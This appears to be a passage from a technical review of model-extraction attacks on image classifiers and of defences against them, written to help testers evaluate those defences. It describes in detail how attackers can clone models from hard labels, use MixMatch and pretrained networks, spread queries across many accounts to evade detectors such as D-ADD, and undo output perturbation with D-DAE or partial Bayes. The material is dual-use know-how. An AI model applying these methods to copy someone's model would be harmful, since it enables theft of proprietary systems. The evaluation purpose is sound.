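Data-free attacks need a great many queries. Cheng and colleagues allowed the label-only attacker 8 million queries on CIFAR-10 and 10 million on CIFAR-100, while the attacker who saw probabilities got 20 million and 200 million. On CIFAR-100, the label-only attacker produced the better clone of the undefended victim with a twentieth of the queries. This is probably because its image generator was better, having started from a network already trained on pictures of unrelated classes. That is another reason not to treat the difference between these two attacks as a measure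 of how much the probabilities help an attacker.

In a further test with natural images, MISLEADER cut clone accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.39% to 54.85%. The scores for one rival defence in that comparison are identical to those Mei and colleagues list for clones trained on probabilities. The clones in this test were therefore probably trained on probabilities too, and the result doesn't show how well MISLEADER resists an attacker who collects only labels for real photographs.

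### Attackers with familiar images and many accounts

D-ADD is the only one of these defences that reduced label-only clones to guessing, but it did so against an attacker who sent unfamiliar-looking images from one account. A determined attacker can use more familiar-looking images and spread them across several accounts.

Oliynyk and colleagues show how capable a label-only attacker can be with better images. They ran 180 attack configurations against each of three CIFAR-10 victims and never used more than 45,000 queries. Their attackers had the original training images, images of the same classes from another source, or images from a text-to-image generator. Even the attack with generated images worked with fewer queries than the victim had training images, and it matched earlier data-free attacks that used about a hundred times as many queries. They think images of the same classes from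 another source may be the greatest threat because they are easy to collect, but only 18% of the 44 earlier attack papers they reviewed used such images.

Images of this kind are a problem for D-ADD. In one of their detection tests, Mei and colleagues used STL-10 photographs to represent honest customers, and they count it as an advantage that the detector accepts most of them. At the same setting, it would also accept most queries from an attacker who sent photographs from STL-10, which includes 100,000 unlabelled images. Mei and colleagues reply that an attacker with plenty of suitable images wouldn't need to copy a model. That is less convincing when the images are unlabelled, because the attacker uses the victim's model to label them.

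The other way to get around D-ADD is to split the attack among many accounts. Mei and colleagues' own attack on CIFAR-10 with natural images used 50,000 queries, far fewer than the 6 million they say an attack needs with natural images or the 20 million without. They argue that splitting an attack would take thousands of accounts, but 50,000 queries spread over the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's complaint is about two each. D-ADD fills each new account's window with training images so that it doesn't flag new customers by mistake. With a window of 16, two queries would leave 14 training images in place, and the account would probably still look normal. A tester can check this by opening fresh simulated accounts, sending a few of the attacker's images from each, and counting how many queries get true labels before D-ADD starts returning random ones.

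## Testing against an attacker who also learns from unlabelled data

An attacker who gets few answers, or altered ones, can compensate by learning from other data. Papers loosely call several such methods "semi-supervised". The attacker can start from a network that someone else has already trained, let the clone guess labels for images the victim never saw, or give the clone an extra task, such as recognising rotated images. All these methods also work with hard labels, so a tester who tries them only on altered probabilities will overrate the defence.

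### Recognising rotated images

S4L, short for self-supervised semi-supervised learning, gives the clone two final layers that share the rest of the network. One predicts the class. The other sees each image turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and predicts the angle. To tell which way up a dog is, the network has to learn features such as legs and heads, and the attacker knows the right angle without asking the victim. For N images, Tang and colleagues minimise

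(1/N) Σ C(y, q(x)) + (1/4N) Σ Σ_j C(j, r(R_j x)),

where C is the cross-entropy, y the victim's answer, q(x) the clone's class prediction, R_j a rotation by j × 90 degrees and r the clone's prediction of the angle. The victim's answer appears only in the first term.

Jagielski and colleagues calculated the rotation term on images they had never sent to the victim. Their victim had learned from a billion Instagram photographs, and the attacker queried it with about 130,000 ImageNet images, a tenth of ImageNet's training set. Adding the rotation term raised the top-five accuracy of the larger of two clones from 84.81% to 86.17%. The smaller clone gained only 0.05 points.

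Tang and colleagues calculated both terms on the same queried images, so their attacker has no unlabelled images, although the attack has the same name.

### Guessing the missing labels

Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *MixMatch*, proposed a more powerful method for ordinary training with few labels. In an extraction attack, the victim supplies those labels. Each training step works as follows:

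1. The attacker makes two randomly cropped or flipped versions of each unlabelled image and averages the clone's predictions for them.
2. The attacker sharpens the average by squaring each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. This turns (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) into (0.78, 0.20, 0.02), which becomes the guessed label.
3. The attacker blends pairs of images, pixel by pixel, and blends their labels in the same proportions. A blend of 80% dog photograph and 20% fox photograph gets the label 0.8 dog, 0.2 fox.
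4. The clone trains on the blended images.

The loss is L_labelled + λ·L_guessed. The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the images the victim labelled. The second is the average squared difference between the guessed label and the clone's prediction. Unlike cross-entropy, the squared difference is bounded, so a bad guess does less harm. For CIFAR-10, Berthelot and colleagues raised λ gradually from zero to 75 over the first 16,000 steps.

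Jagielski and colleagues turned MixMatch into an extraction attack in 2019 and tested it on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table shows clone accuracy with and without the unlabelled images.

| Victim and its accuracy | Training method | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 97.36% | Victim's answers only | 79.25% | 89.47% | 94.25% |
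| SVHN, 97.36% | MixMatch | 95.82% | 96.87% | 97.07% |
| CIFAR-10, 95.75% | Victim's answers only | 53.35% | 73.47% | 86.51% |
| CIFAR-10, 95.75% | MixMatch | 87.98% | 90.63% | 93.29% |

On both datasets, MixMatch with 250 queries beat ordinary training with 4,000 queries. At Google's 2016 price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, 250 queries would have cost about 13 cents. But this attacker had an unusual advantage, because the unlabelled images were the victim's own training set with the labels removed.

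The gains on commercial services were much smaller. Liang, Li and Pang (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, attacked services that recognise facial expressions, using between 256 and 8,192 queries. MixMatch raised average fidelity by 1.12 and 1.44 points on two datasets with Microsoft's service, and by 5.91 points on one dataset with Amazon's. The biggest gain came with 256 queries, the fewest used, when fidelity to Amazon's model rose from 41.41% to 49.73%.

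Liang and colleagues suggest that commercial models are more complex and learn from more data. They describe the earlier experiment as an attack on a one-layer network, but Jagielski and colleagues used a 28-layer one, so the part of the explanation about complexity fails. The task may matter more. MixMatch works best when images of the same class form natural groups, as pictures of ships and frogs do. Photographs of faces may group by person or lighting instead of expression, which would make the clone's guesses less useful.

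MixMatch also made the clones less useful for planning further attacks. With 2,048 queries to Amazon's service, agreement on images designed to cause errors fell from 18.59% to 15.7%, even though ordinary fidelity rose. Liang and colleagues think this happens because blending images smooths the clone's class boundaries, and such attacks depend on the exact shape of those boundaries. For a tester concerned about these attacks, the clone with the highest accuracy or fidelity may therefore not be the most dangerous.

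### Starting from a pretrained network

An attacker can also download a network that already has good features and replace its final layer with a new one for the victim's classes. The attacker then trains either the whole network or only the new layer on the victim's answers, using ordinary cross-entropy loss. These networks have often learned from human labels, so their training data isn't strictly unlabelled, but the victim didn't label any of it.

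In the label-only tests by Oliynyk and colleagues, pretrained clones of CIFAR-10 victims reached about 82% accuracy with 1,000 queries, while clones trained from scratch reached 48% to 50%. With 45,000 queries, the pretrained clones reached about 95% and the others about 90%. The pretrained clones also had a different architecture, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap. These attackers queried the victim with its own training images. When they used images of the same classes from another source, the pretrained clones reached 69% to 73% with 1,000 queries.

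Attackers who start from newer pretrained networks are stronger still. In *Examining the Threat Landscape*, Raj and Varma (2025) gave an attacker hard labels for 5,000 random ImageNet images. The clone was ViT-L/16, a large image network pretrained on 14 million images in 21,841 categories, and the attacker trained only its final layer. The victims in the table were also pretrained networks and had only their final layer trained on CIFAR-10.

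| Victim's network | Victim accuracy | Clone accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.74% | 82.97% | 73.20% |
| ResNet-34 | 81.96% | 88.92% | 77.85% |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.12% | 93.79% | 91.10% |
| ViT-L/16 | 97.61% | 94.53% | 94.28% |

Raj and Varma conclude that victims built on large pretrained networks are easier to copy, since the attacker can get the same features. In the last row, the victim and the clone differ only in their final layers. But part of the rise in fidelity comes from the victims' higher accuracy, because clones learn a victim's correct answers much more easily than its mistakes. When Raj and Varma trained all of the victims' layers, every victim reached between 96% and 99% accuracy. Clone accuracy then stayed between 91% and 95% and was not clearly higher for either kind of victim, though fidelity was still higher for the ViT victims.

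The clones of the two ResNet victims were more accurate than the victims, by 2.23 and 6.96 points. Good features evidently kept the clones from copying some of the victims' mistakes. They may also keep clones from learning scattered false labels from a defence, although Raj and Varma didn't test a defence. Pretraining didn't make every victim easy to copy. With the same 5,000 queries, the best clones had a fidelity of 60.52% on a set of 67 kinds of indoor scene and 62.94% on Caltech256, where the attacker had only about 20 queries per class.

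The benefit of pretraining also varies by task. Liang and colleagues found that it helped only slightly with facial expressions, but with film reviews it raised one clone's fidelity to Amazon's model from 36.39% to 84.50%. Testing a text classifier against a clone trained from scratch is therefore a poor guide to what a real attacker could do, because a real attacker would almost certainly download a pretrained network.

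Choosing the queries carefully seems to matter less, although Zhao and colleagues name it, along with pretraining, as a reason attackers with suitable images succeed. When Liang and colleagues picked images that covered the clone's features evenly, fidelity to Microsoft's model rose by less than one point on one dataset and fell on another. Random queries are a reasonable default for a test.

### Why the rotation clone did badly against ModelGuard-W

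In Tang and colleagues' Caltech256 results, the accuracy of the S4L clone falls from 81.22% without a defence to 52.25% under ModelGuard-W, which shifts probability towards unlikely classes. The clone was still training on the altered probabilities, and S4L's rotation task contains no information about classes that could correct them, so the drop is not good evidence that the defence stops semi-supervised attackers in general.

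The same study separates the two effects in a test without ModelGuard-W, which ran S4L against a service that returns only hard labels. An attacker can get the same training data from ModelGuard-W by keeping only the top labels. The table shows the results for natural images.

| Victim | S4L, no defence | S4L on ModelGuard-W's probabilities | S4L on hard labels | Plain label-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
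| Caltech256 | 81.22% | 52.25% | 72.67% | 72.47% |
| CUB200 | 66.21% | 25.16% | 45.58% | 49.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.82% | 48.16% | 55.37% | 55.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.99% | 71.23% | 83.72% | 83.51% |

This attacker would regain 7 to 20 points by switching to labels. The rotation task itself contributes almost nothing. S4L with hard labels is within about 0.2 points of the plain label-only attack on three victims, and 3.52 points worse on CUB200. Without a defence, S4L also did worse than the direct-query attack on all four victims.

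The set-up makes that less surprising. Every clone started from ImageNet weights, so it already had good features, and the rotation task used no new images. The rotation task may only have interfered with how the shared layers learned the classes. These results therefore can't show how a defence performs against an attacker with a large collection of unlabelled images.

MixMatch would have the same problem with altered probabilities, because the clone produces the guessed labels for the unlabelled images. Suppose the clone has learned to reproduce the answer (0.46, 0.09, 0.45) from the earlier example. Sharpening turns this into (0.50, 0.02, 0.48), so the attacker trains on a near tie for images the victim never saw. With hard labels, the clone learns (1, 0, 0) instead. Berthelot and colleagues designed MixMatch for hard labels, so an attacker would naturally use them, and a defence that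 leaves the top label unchanged cannot affect the result.

In the QUEEN paper, Chen and colleagues add to the confusion over the name S4L by using it for averaging the victim's answers to several altered versions of each query, which is close to what Tang and colleagues call the smoothing attack. On CUB200, their S4L clone fell to 0.5% accuracy under QUEEN, the same as guessing, while their label-only clone reached 69.88%. Averaging altered probabilities didn't help the attacker, but this result doesn't show how QUEEN would fare against rotation or MixMatch, so the S4L rows of the two studies aren't comparable.

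### Defences that count, price or screen queries

Some defences leave the model's answers unchanged and try to make an attack too expensive or too easy to detect. They rely on attackers needing many queries or sending unusual ones. An attacker with suitable unlabelled images may not need many queries or unusual ones.

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that makes users solve a puzzle before they can read an answer. The server sends a string, and the user's computer searches for an ending to add to it so that the hash of the result, a kind of digital fingerprint, begins with k zero bits. This takes 2^k attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work. The server can check the solution with a single calculation.

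The difficulty depends on how much the user appears to have learned. The owner trains many small models, called teachers, on separate parts of the training data and lets them vote on each query. If n* teachers choose the winning class and n_i choose class i, the owner calculates

½ Σ erfc((n* − n_i)/2σ),

summed over the losing classes. This is the chance that random noise of size σ, added to the votes, would change the winner. For CIFAR-10, Dziedzic and colleagues use 50 teachers and σ = 2. A vote of 45 to 5 gives practically zero, while 27 to 23 gives about 0.08. Queries that divide the teachers count as more revealing. The server adds up each user's total, compares it with the total expected from an honest user after the same number of queries, and makes the puzzles exponentially harder as the difference grows.

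The table shows the time needed to get the answers for CIFAR-10 and the accuracy of the resulting clone. The honest user sends images similar to the training data. Dziedzic and colleagues trained an ordinary clone on the answers that user received, for comparison.

| User | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Clone accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 9,000 | 148 s | 182 s | 65.7% |
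| MixMatch attacker | 8,000 | 132 s | 163 s | 91.7% |
| KnockoffNet, CIFAR-100 images | 9,000 | 148 s | 23,921 s | 64.0% |
| KnockoffNet, CIFAR-100 images | 30,000 | 494 s | 86,185 s | 87.8% |

The puzzles made the smaller KnockoffNet attack about 160 times slower, but added only 31 seconds to the MixMatch attack. That was a 24% increase, about the same as the honest user's. The MixMatch attacker sent nearly as many queries as the honest user, so the small increase in this test was mainly due to the kind of image it sent. The teachers agreed about as often on the attacker's images as on the honest user's, so the defence did not give the attacker harder puzzles.

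An attacker who also learns from unlabelled data needs fewer answers from the victim. The larger KnockoffNet attack took almost 24 hours and produced a clone with 87.8% accuracy. Jagielski and colleagues' MixMatch clone reached 87.98% with 250 queries, though against a different victim. At KnockoffNet's average of 2.9 seconds per query, 250 queries would take about 12 minutes, so a defence that makes suspected attackers wait longer for answers would barely slow this attack, even if it correctly identified the attacker.

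Making the puzzles harder for everyone would also make honest customers wait longer. Dziedzic and colleagues tested honest users only with images like the training data. A customer with unusual photographs might face puzzles as hard as those given to a KnockoffNet attacker, so a tester should measure the waiting time for such customers too.

Detectors have a similar weakness. PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues proposed along with their synthetic attack, checks whether the distances between a user's queries follow a normal distribution, on the assumption that an honest user's will. Attackers who mix real images with slightly altered copies fail this check because many of the distances are unusually small. But as Dziedzic and colleagues point out, PRADA doesn't generalise to attacks that use only natural images. MixMatch crops, flips and blends images on the attacker's own computer, so the service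 receives only ordinary photographs.

Like D-ADD, detectors that look for unfamiliar images would probably miss this attacker. A detector that learns from examples of attackers' natural images can't be trained until the defender has such examples. A small attack also leaves any detector less evidence.

QUEEN changes no top labels until a user's queries to a class pass its threshold, so a label-only attacker who stops early gets only the victim's true labels. Chen and colleagues offer a formula for how many truthful answers to sensitive queries the owner can allow:

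ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the clone's error and δ the error probability. For an error of 4.18% and δ = 0.05, the formula allows 1,056 answers. MixMatch reached that error on SVHN with 250. The formula has the form of a standard bound on how many examples are enough to estimate an error rate reliably. A bound of that kind doesn't show that a learner with fewer examples must fail, and it takes no account of what the clone learns from unlabelled images.

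A useful way to test any of these defences is to repeat the attack with budgets of 250, 1,000 and 4,000 queries, using hard labels and images similar to the victim's training data. At each budget, the tester should record how many answers the defence altered, delayed or refused before the attack ended. If the number is close to zero, the attack ran almost as if there were no defence.

### When the victim only supplies labels

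Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that when an attacker already has the right images, querying the victim mostly saves the attacker the work of labelling. They gave an attacker random shares of a CIFAR-10 victim's training images and trained clones on the victim's probabilities, its top labels, or the true labels from the dataset. At every share, the three kinds of label produced almost equally accurate clones. With the victim's probabilities, clones reached 79.21% accuracy using a tenth of the images and 92.09% using half, against 95.54% for the victim. Clones also learned no faster from the victim's answers than from the true labels. A language task showed the same pattern.

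The MixMatch results fit this argument. Berthelot and colleagues reached 88.92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 250 true labels, and Jagielski and colleagues reached 87.98% with 250 answers from a victim model. With 4,000 labels or answers, the figures were 93.76% and 93.29%. These are separate studies, but both used the same type of network, and neither comparison suggests that the victim's answers were more useful than true labels.

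Altering the probabilities doesn't hinder such an attacker, because the probabilities weren't helping. They help more when the queries differ from the training data and the attacker has few suitable images, as Shafran and colleagues also found. This agrees with the earlier contrast between Ullah and Khojasteh's results on CIFAR-100 and those of Tang and colleagues.

Shafran and colleagues conclude that researchers often exaggerate the practical threat, since the attacker may pay about as much as the owner did. They estimate that labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images by hand would cost $2,000 to $2,400. An attacker who has no images and needs 20 million queries would save money only if each query cost less than $0.00012, while one with 3,000 suitable images would break even at $0.80 per query.

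MixMatch strengthens this argument for simple tasks, where it can train a model with only 250 labels. At the Amazon estimate of $0.04 per label, these cost $10, and one person could label the images in about an hour. No defence can make copying such a model much more expensive than that, because the attacker can always label the images without the victim.

Defences have more effect on attackers who lack suitable images. Shafran and colleagues built a victim model that, like Adaptive Misinformation, answered normally when it was confident and gave false answers otherwise. Its false answers were consistent among similar inputs. Attackers with few suitable images had relied on queries from other collections, and their accuracy fell to about the level they could reach without those queries, or lower. Attackers with plenty of suitable images lost little accuracy.

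The argument is weaker when labelling needs expensive specialists, as it can for medical images, which Shafran and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker who wants to find the victim's weaknesses also needs to see the victim's own mistakes, which true labels don't show. And some victims' answers are better training data than the available labels. Jagielski and colleagues trained clones with rotation on a tenth of ImageNet, and the best one reached 64.5% with answers from the Instagram-trained victim, compared with 62.5% with ImageNet's own labels. The gain is modest for a victim trained on a billion images, but the attacker couldn't have got it by paying a labelling service.

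A tester can measure the victim's contribution by training another clone with the same images, network and method, but with true labels. If the clone trained on the victim's answers is no more accurate than this one, a defence protects little more than the cost of labelling the images. If it is ten points more accurate, a defence also protects the knowledge behind that gain. The tester should compare fidelity too, since a clone trained on true labels can match the victim's accuracy while copying few of its errors.

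## Testing against an attacker who tries to undo the defence

An attacker who suspects the returned probabilities are false can try to repair them before training the clone. At best, this recovery attack does as well as a direct-query attack on the undefended victim. On Caltech256, the direct-query attack is 10.53 points better than training on labels alone.

Tang and colleagues make the cautious assumption that the attacker knows how the defence works and can run it on any list of probabilities. Much of what follows depends on this assumption.

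### Three ways to estimate the true answer

Smoothing, which averages the answers to several cropped or flipped copies of each image, requires no knowledge of the defence. It works well against scattered errors, which differ between copies and tend to cancel out. In *Neural Honeytrace*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested it on DAWN, a watermark that returns wrong labels for some queries so that the owner can later look for the same errors in a clone. On CIFAR-10, smoothing cut the watermark's success rate from 49.11% to 6.45%, while clone accuracy stayed at about 85%. Smoothing helps much less if the defence alters the answers for all the copies in the same way. ModelGuard-W moves probability to the least likely class, and if that class is the same for every copy, the average is as distorted as a single answer.

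D-DAE trains a network to turn altered answers back into true ones:

1. The attacker trains small "shadow" models on public images with known labels.
2. The attacker collects the shadow models' answers and runs the defence on them, which gives pairs of true and altered answers.
3. A restoring network learns to predict the true answer in each pair from the altered one.
4. The attacker applies this network to the victim's answers and trains the clone on the results.

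Tang and colleagues used 20 shadow models, a million pairs and a three-layer restoring network. They left out D-DAE's other component, a detector that identifies a service's defence, because their attacker already knows which defence is in use. *Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* (2024) describes an attack that uses both components. It raised clone accuracy by up to 82.42% and showed promise against commercial services from Microsoft Azure and Face++. *BESA* (2025) extends trained recovery to encoders, which return long lists of features instead of class probabilities, and reports improvements of up to 24.63% over existing attacks.

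Partial Bayes replaces the restoring network with a lookup table. The attacker lists many possible true answers, runs the defence on each and stores each true answer with its altered version. For each answer from the service, the attacker finds the entries whose altered versions closely match it and averages their true answers. This average approximates E[y | ŷ], the expected true answer y given the altered answer ŷ, which is the estimate with the lowest expected squared error. A complete table would be impossibly large, so Tang and colleagues used one with a million entries. They also trained D-DAE's restoring network on this table and called the result D-DAE+.

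### What recovery restores

The table shows clone accuracy on Caltech256 with natural images, as measured by Tang and colleagues. The undefended direct-query clone reached 83.00%.

| Defence | Direct-query | Smoothing | D-DAE | D-DAE+ | Partial Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse sigmoid | 76.92% | 75.98% | 80.76% | 81.67% | 82.81% |
| MAD | 66.20% | 68.36% | 80.16% | 81.62% | 82.80% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 76.22% | 74.02% | 77.38% | 77.52% | 82.78% |
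| Rounding | 79.53% | 78.75% | 75.20% | 79.59% | 81.76% |
| ModelGuard-W | 56.02% | 53.53% | 50.97% | 73.16% | 80.83% |
| ModelGuard-S | 71.72% | 74.05% | 74.28% | 74.97% | 75.17% |
| Hard labels only | 72.47% | 75.81% | 73.23% | 69.95% | 68.31% |

Partial Bayes almost completely undid the first four defences, and it recovered 24.81 of the 26.98 points that ModelGuard-W had taken from the direct-query clone. ModelGuard-W is the strongest defence against an attacker who trains directly on the returned probabilities, but ModelGuard-S and hard labels are much stronger against one who first tries to recover the original probabilities.

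D-DAE, which needs only public images and a copy of the defence, undid most of the damage from MAD but did worse than no recovery at all against ModelGuard-W, and the same happened on the other three victims. Chen and colleagues repeated the test and got a different result. On Caltech256, D-DAE raised the clone's accuracy under ModelGuard-W from 53.37% to 68.31%, still below the 72.98% their attacker reached with labels alone. The restoring network may depend heavily on how closely the shadow models' answers resemble the victim's, so one failed attempt with D-DAE is weak evidence that a defence resists recovery. D-DAE also backfired when Xu and colleagues tested it against their own watermark on CIFAR-10, producing a clone with 61.08% accuracy, compared with 83.23% for a clone trained on the answers as received.

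### How much the lookup table gives away

An important limitation of the partial Bayes results is that they rely on the victim's true answers to the attacker's queries, which a real attacker wouldn't have. To keep the table small, Tang and colleagues generated 20 entries around each of those answers, although they point out that the attacker doesn't know which entries belong to which image.

The entries are also close to the true answers. Tang and colleagues drew them from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random lists of probabilities around a chosen average. If the true probability is m, the variance of the generated one is m(1 − m)/(s + 1). They set s to eight times the number of classes, which is 2,048 for Caltech256. Entries generated from a top probability of 0.60 therefore typically differ from it by only about 0.01 on Caltech256, and by about 0.05 on CIFAR-10.

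This probably explains a puzzling result for Adaptive Misinformation. On CUB200, partial Bayes reached 71.61% under this defence, slightly above the 71.28% for an undefended victim, even though the defence's false answers barely contain the true ones. The defence mixes the true answer with one from a second network, and when the top probability is 0.05 below the cut-off, the true answer's weight is about 2 × 10⁻²². A false answer may still work well for finding the right entries in a table built from the true answers. D-DAE, which had no such table, reached 39.09%, below the 52.09% of the direct-query attack.

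Partial Bayes is therefore best read as an estimate of the worst case, not a strict upper limit. Tang and colleagues note that an incomplete table can bias the estimates and that they could not test a complete one. A tester should report D-DAE alongside it, and could build a table around the answers of a clone trained on labels, which a real attacker would have.

Chen and colleagues list the same kind of table among their attacks on QUEEN:

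| Victim | No defence, direct-query | QUEEN, direct-query | QUEEN, label-only | QUEEN, D-DAE | QUEEN, partial Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 83.57% | 0.39% | 69.41% | 66.26% | 72.44% |
| CUB200 | 80.79% | 0.5% | 69.88% | 70.19% | 69.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.74% | 1.0% | 53.47% | 58.37% | 56.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.42% | 10.00% | 81.17% | 78.21% | 84.24% |

Recovery attacks raise the accuracy of these clones from chance to a useful level, and Chen and colleagues concede that QUEEN cannot completely stop such attacks. But an attacker could have gained most of that improvement from the labels alone. The better of the two recovery attacks beats the label-only attack by between 0.31 and 4.90 points, and on three victim models it remains at least eight points below the undefended result. QUEEN therefore removes some of the accuracy an attacker would have gained from the probabilities,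 though far less than the direct-query column suggests.

### Why a large distortion can be easy to undo

ModelGuard-W turns the answer (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) from the earlier example into (0.46, 0.09, 0.45) at a distortion limit of 0.70. An attacker who knows the rule and the limit can work out that the defence moved 0.35 to the least likely class, so class 3 started at 0.10 and classes 1 and 2 totalled 0.90. The attacker can't tell the exact split between classes 1 and 2, because (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) and (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) would have produced the same altered answer.

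The average of these three candidates is (0.55, 0.35, 0.10). Training an untrained clone on this average gives a signal about 10 degrees from the one the true answer would give, compared with 82 degrees for the altered answer. The altered answer is 0.70 away from the truth, but the candidates are at most 0.20 apart, and recovery depends on the distance between candidates. A defence can therefore change every answer a lot and still hide very little if only a few similar true answers could have produced each altered one.

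Reverse sigmoid hides even less from an attacker who knows its formula. With the Caltech256 setting, before rescaling, it maps two different probabilities to the same value only if they differ by less than 0.002.

To stop an attacker from recovering the model's true answers, a defence has to return the same output for true answers that differ widely. Rounding does this only slightly, since a probability rounded to 0.3 must have been between 0.25 and 0.35. Rounding also doesn't generally stop attackers who calculate a network's parameters from its numerical outputs. According to *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026), such an attacker can cope with rounding by comparing outputs for inputs that are further apart.

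### The entropy bound

Tang and colleagues express this as a limit on every possible recovery method. Let Y be the true answers to N queries with C classes, Ŷ the altered answers and Ỹ the attacker's estimates. Then

E‖Ỹ − Y‖² ≥ (NC / 2πe) · exp(2h(Y | Ŷ) / NC).

The left side is the expected squared error of the estimates. On the right, h(Y | Ŷ) is the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the attacker remains about the true answers after seeing the altered ones. If it is high, no method can estimate the true answers accurately, however much computing power the attacker has.

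The proof combines two facts. First, the best estimate is the average of the possible true answers, and its expected squared error is their variance. Second, the normal distribution has the highest entropy for a given variance, so high entropy requires high variance.

If the attacker is estimating a single number and knows only that it lies in an interval of width w, with all values equally likely, the entropy is ln w and the bound is w²/17.1. Guessing the midpoint gives a mean squared error of w²/12, which is fairly close to the bound, and doubling w quadruples both.

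For real answers, the calculation has to leave out one class per answer. The probabilities add up to 1, so the others determine the last one, and including it would make the entropy minus infinity and the bound zero.

Chen and colleagues cite the same bound in support of QUEEN. But the bound holds for every defence, including very weak ones, so it supports QUEEN only if QUEEN leaves the attacker very uncertain. It also limits the accuracy of the recovered probabilities, not of the clone. The evidence linking the two is experimental. When Tang and colleagues made ModelGuard-S less coarse, the recovery error fell and clone accuracy rose.

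### ModelGuard-S

ModelGuard-S is designed to keep the conditional entropy high by replacing groups of true answers with a single representative (quantisation). For each class, the service keeps an ordered list of representatives for answers that rank that class first. The lists start empty. For each new answer, the service returns the first representative on the relevant list that is within the distortion limit, even if a later one is closer. If none is within the limit, it adds the new answer to the end of the list and returns that answer.

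The table shows an example with a distortion limit of 0.5. All five answers have class 1 on top.

| Query | True answer | Distance from A | Returned answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0 | Itself, stored as A |
| 2 | (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) | 0.20 | A |
| 3 | (0.78, 0.12, 0.10) | 0.36 | A |
| 4 | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.60 | Itself, stored as B |
| 5 | (0.78, 0.12, 0.10) | 0.36 | A |

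An attacker who receives A can't tell the first three answers apart. The answers to queries 2 and 3 are 0.56 apart, whereas the ModelGuard-W candidates were at most 0.20 apart at a higher distortion limit.

Query 5 repeats query 3 and shows why the order matters. By then B is closer, at a distance of 0.24, so a service that returned the nearest representative would switch from A to B. The attacker would learn that the true answer lies where the regions around A and B overlap. Tang and colleagues measured this leak by sending all 50,000 queries twice to a service that used the nearest representative. On Caltech256, 2,335 answers changed, and averaging the two versions cut the mean recovery error for those answers from 0.300 to 0.193. Fewer than 5% of answers changed on any victim, too few to affect clone accuracy noticeably, but returning the first match removes the leak and has no downside.

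The defence may also leak true answers if the owner keeps separate lists for each account. The published algorithm describes a single user and returns the true answer whenever it adds a representative. With separate lists, a new account would therefore get a true answer to its first query in every class. An attacker with thousands of accounts could collect many true answers this way, so all accounts should share the same lists. A tester should send the same images from several new accounts and compare the answers.

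### Returning only the top label

Returning only hard labels is the coarsest version of the same idea, with one representative for each class. This leaves recovery attacks little information to use. On CUB200, partial Bayes lowered clone accuracy from 49.10% with the unmodified labels to 33.76%. Smoothing was the most successful attack in this case.

The table compares the highest clone accuracy that Tang and colleagues found under each defence.

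| Victim | ModelGuard-W | ModelGuard-S | Hard labels only | Largest distortion, hard labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 80.83% | 75.17% | 75.81% | 1.99 |
| CUB200 | 67.69% | 55.56% | 53.33% | 1.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.54% | 59.74% | 61.19% | 1.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.63% | 85.36% | 86.16% | 1.80 |

No label-preserving defence can protect a model better than returning only the labels, because the attacker can reduce each answer to its label. ModelGuard-S appears to beat hard labels on three of the four victims, but that advantage can't hold against the best possible attacker. As with ModelGuard-W, the attacker can reduce the answers to labels before smoothing and get the hard-label result, so the best attacker on Caltech256 reaches at least 75.81% under ModelGuard-S, not 75.17%.

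ModelGuard-S degrades the output for honest users less than hard labels do. It kept the distortion to 1.0, about half the maximum for hard labels, and customers still get some information about the victim's confidence. On Caltech256 and the two CIFAR victims, it protected about as well as hard labels. On CUB200, the probabilities it returned gained the attacker at least 2.23 points. An owner whose customers read only the top label has no reason to use it instead of hard labels.

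### Random noise and repeated queries

If a defence adds fresh random noise to every answer, the attacker can send the same image many times and average the answers. With independent noise that averages to zero, 100 repeats cut the typical error to a tenth. Ullah and Khojasteh conclude that repetition can undo any defence that randomises each query separately.

Tang and colleagues note that repeating a query and averaging the answers reveals the true answer only if the noise averages to zero. A service that usually adds probability to the same wrong class will still seem to favour that class after a thousand repeats. Tang and colleagues therefore treat a random defence as equivalent to a deterministic one that always returns the average. *ADAGE* (2025), a defence for graph neural networks that flips labels or adds noise to the returned features, still prevented copying when the attacker repeated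 each query up to 200 times. Repeats also cost money, and 200 per image would turn 50,000 queries into 10 million.

If a defence always adds the same noise to a given image, an attacker can't remove the noise by repeating the query. But if a slightly cropped copy gets new noise, the attacker can average the answers over several such copies. Training the clone also averages out noise across similar images. *Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) shows mathematically why the structure of the noise matters, for models that return a number and an attacker who estimates each output from nearby queries. With two input variables and independent noise, the squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2) for n queries, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many queries. If the noise is correlated across many queries, the error may shrink only in proportion to n^(−γ) for some small γ. With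 γ = 0.1, the same improvement would take 10 billion times as many queries. These results don't apply directly to deep image classifiers, but they fit the earlier evidence that consistent errors are harder to average out than scattered ones.

A tester should send some images several times unchanged, and send slightly altered copies of others. QUEEN needs both checks because it picks its stand-in clones at random for each query, so its reversed answers to the same image may differ. It also returns the true answer to a query close to one it has recorded. Chen and colleagues don't make clear whether QUEEN records queries it has answered falsely. If it does, an attacker could get the true answer by sending the query again.

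### Can an attacker invert ADS-C?

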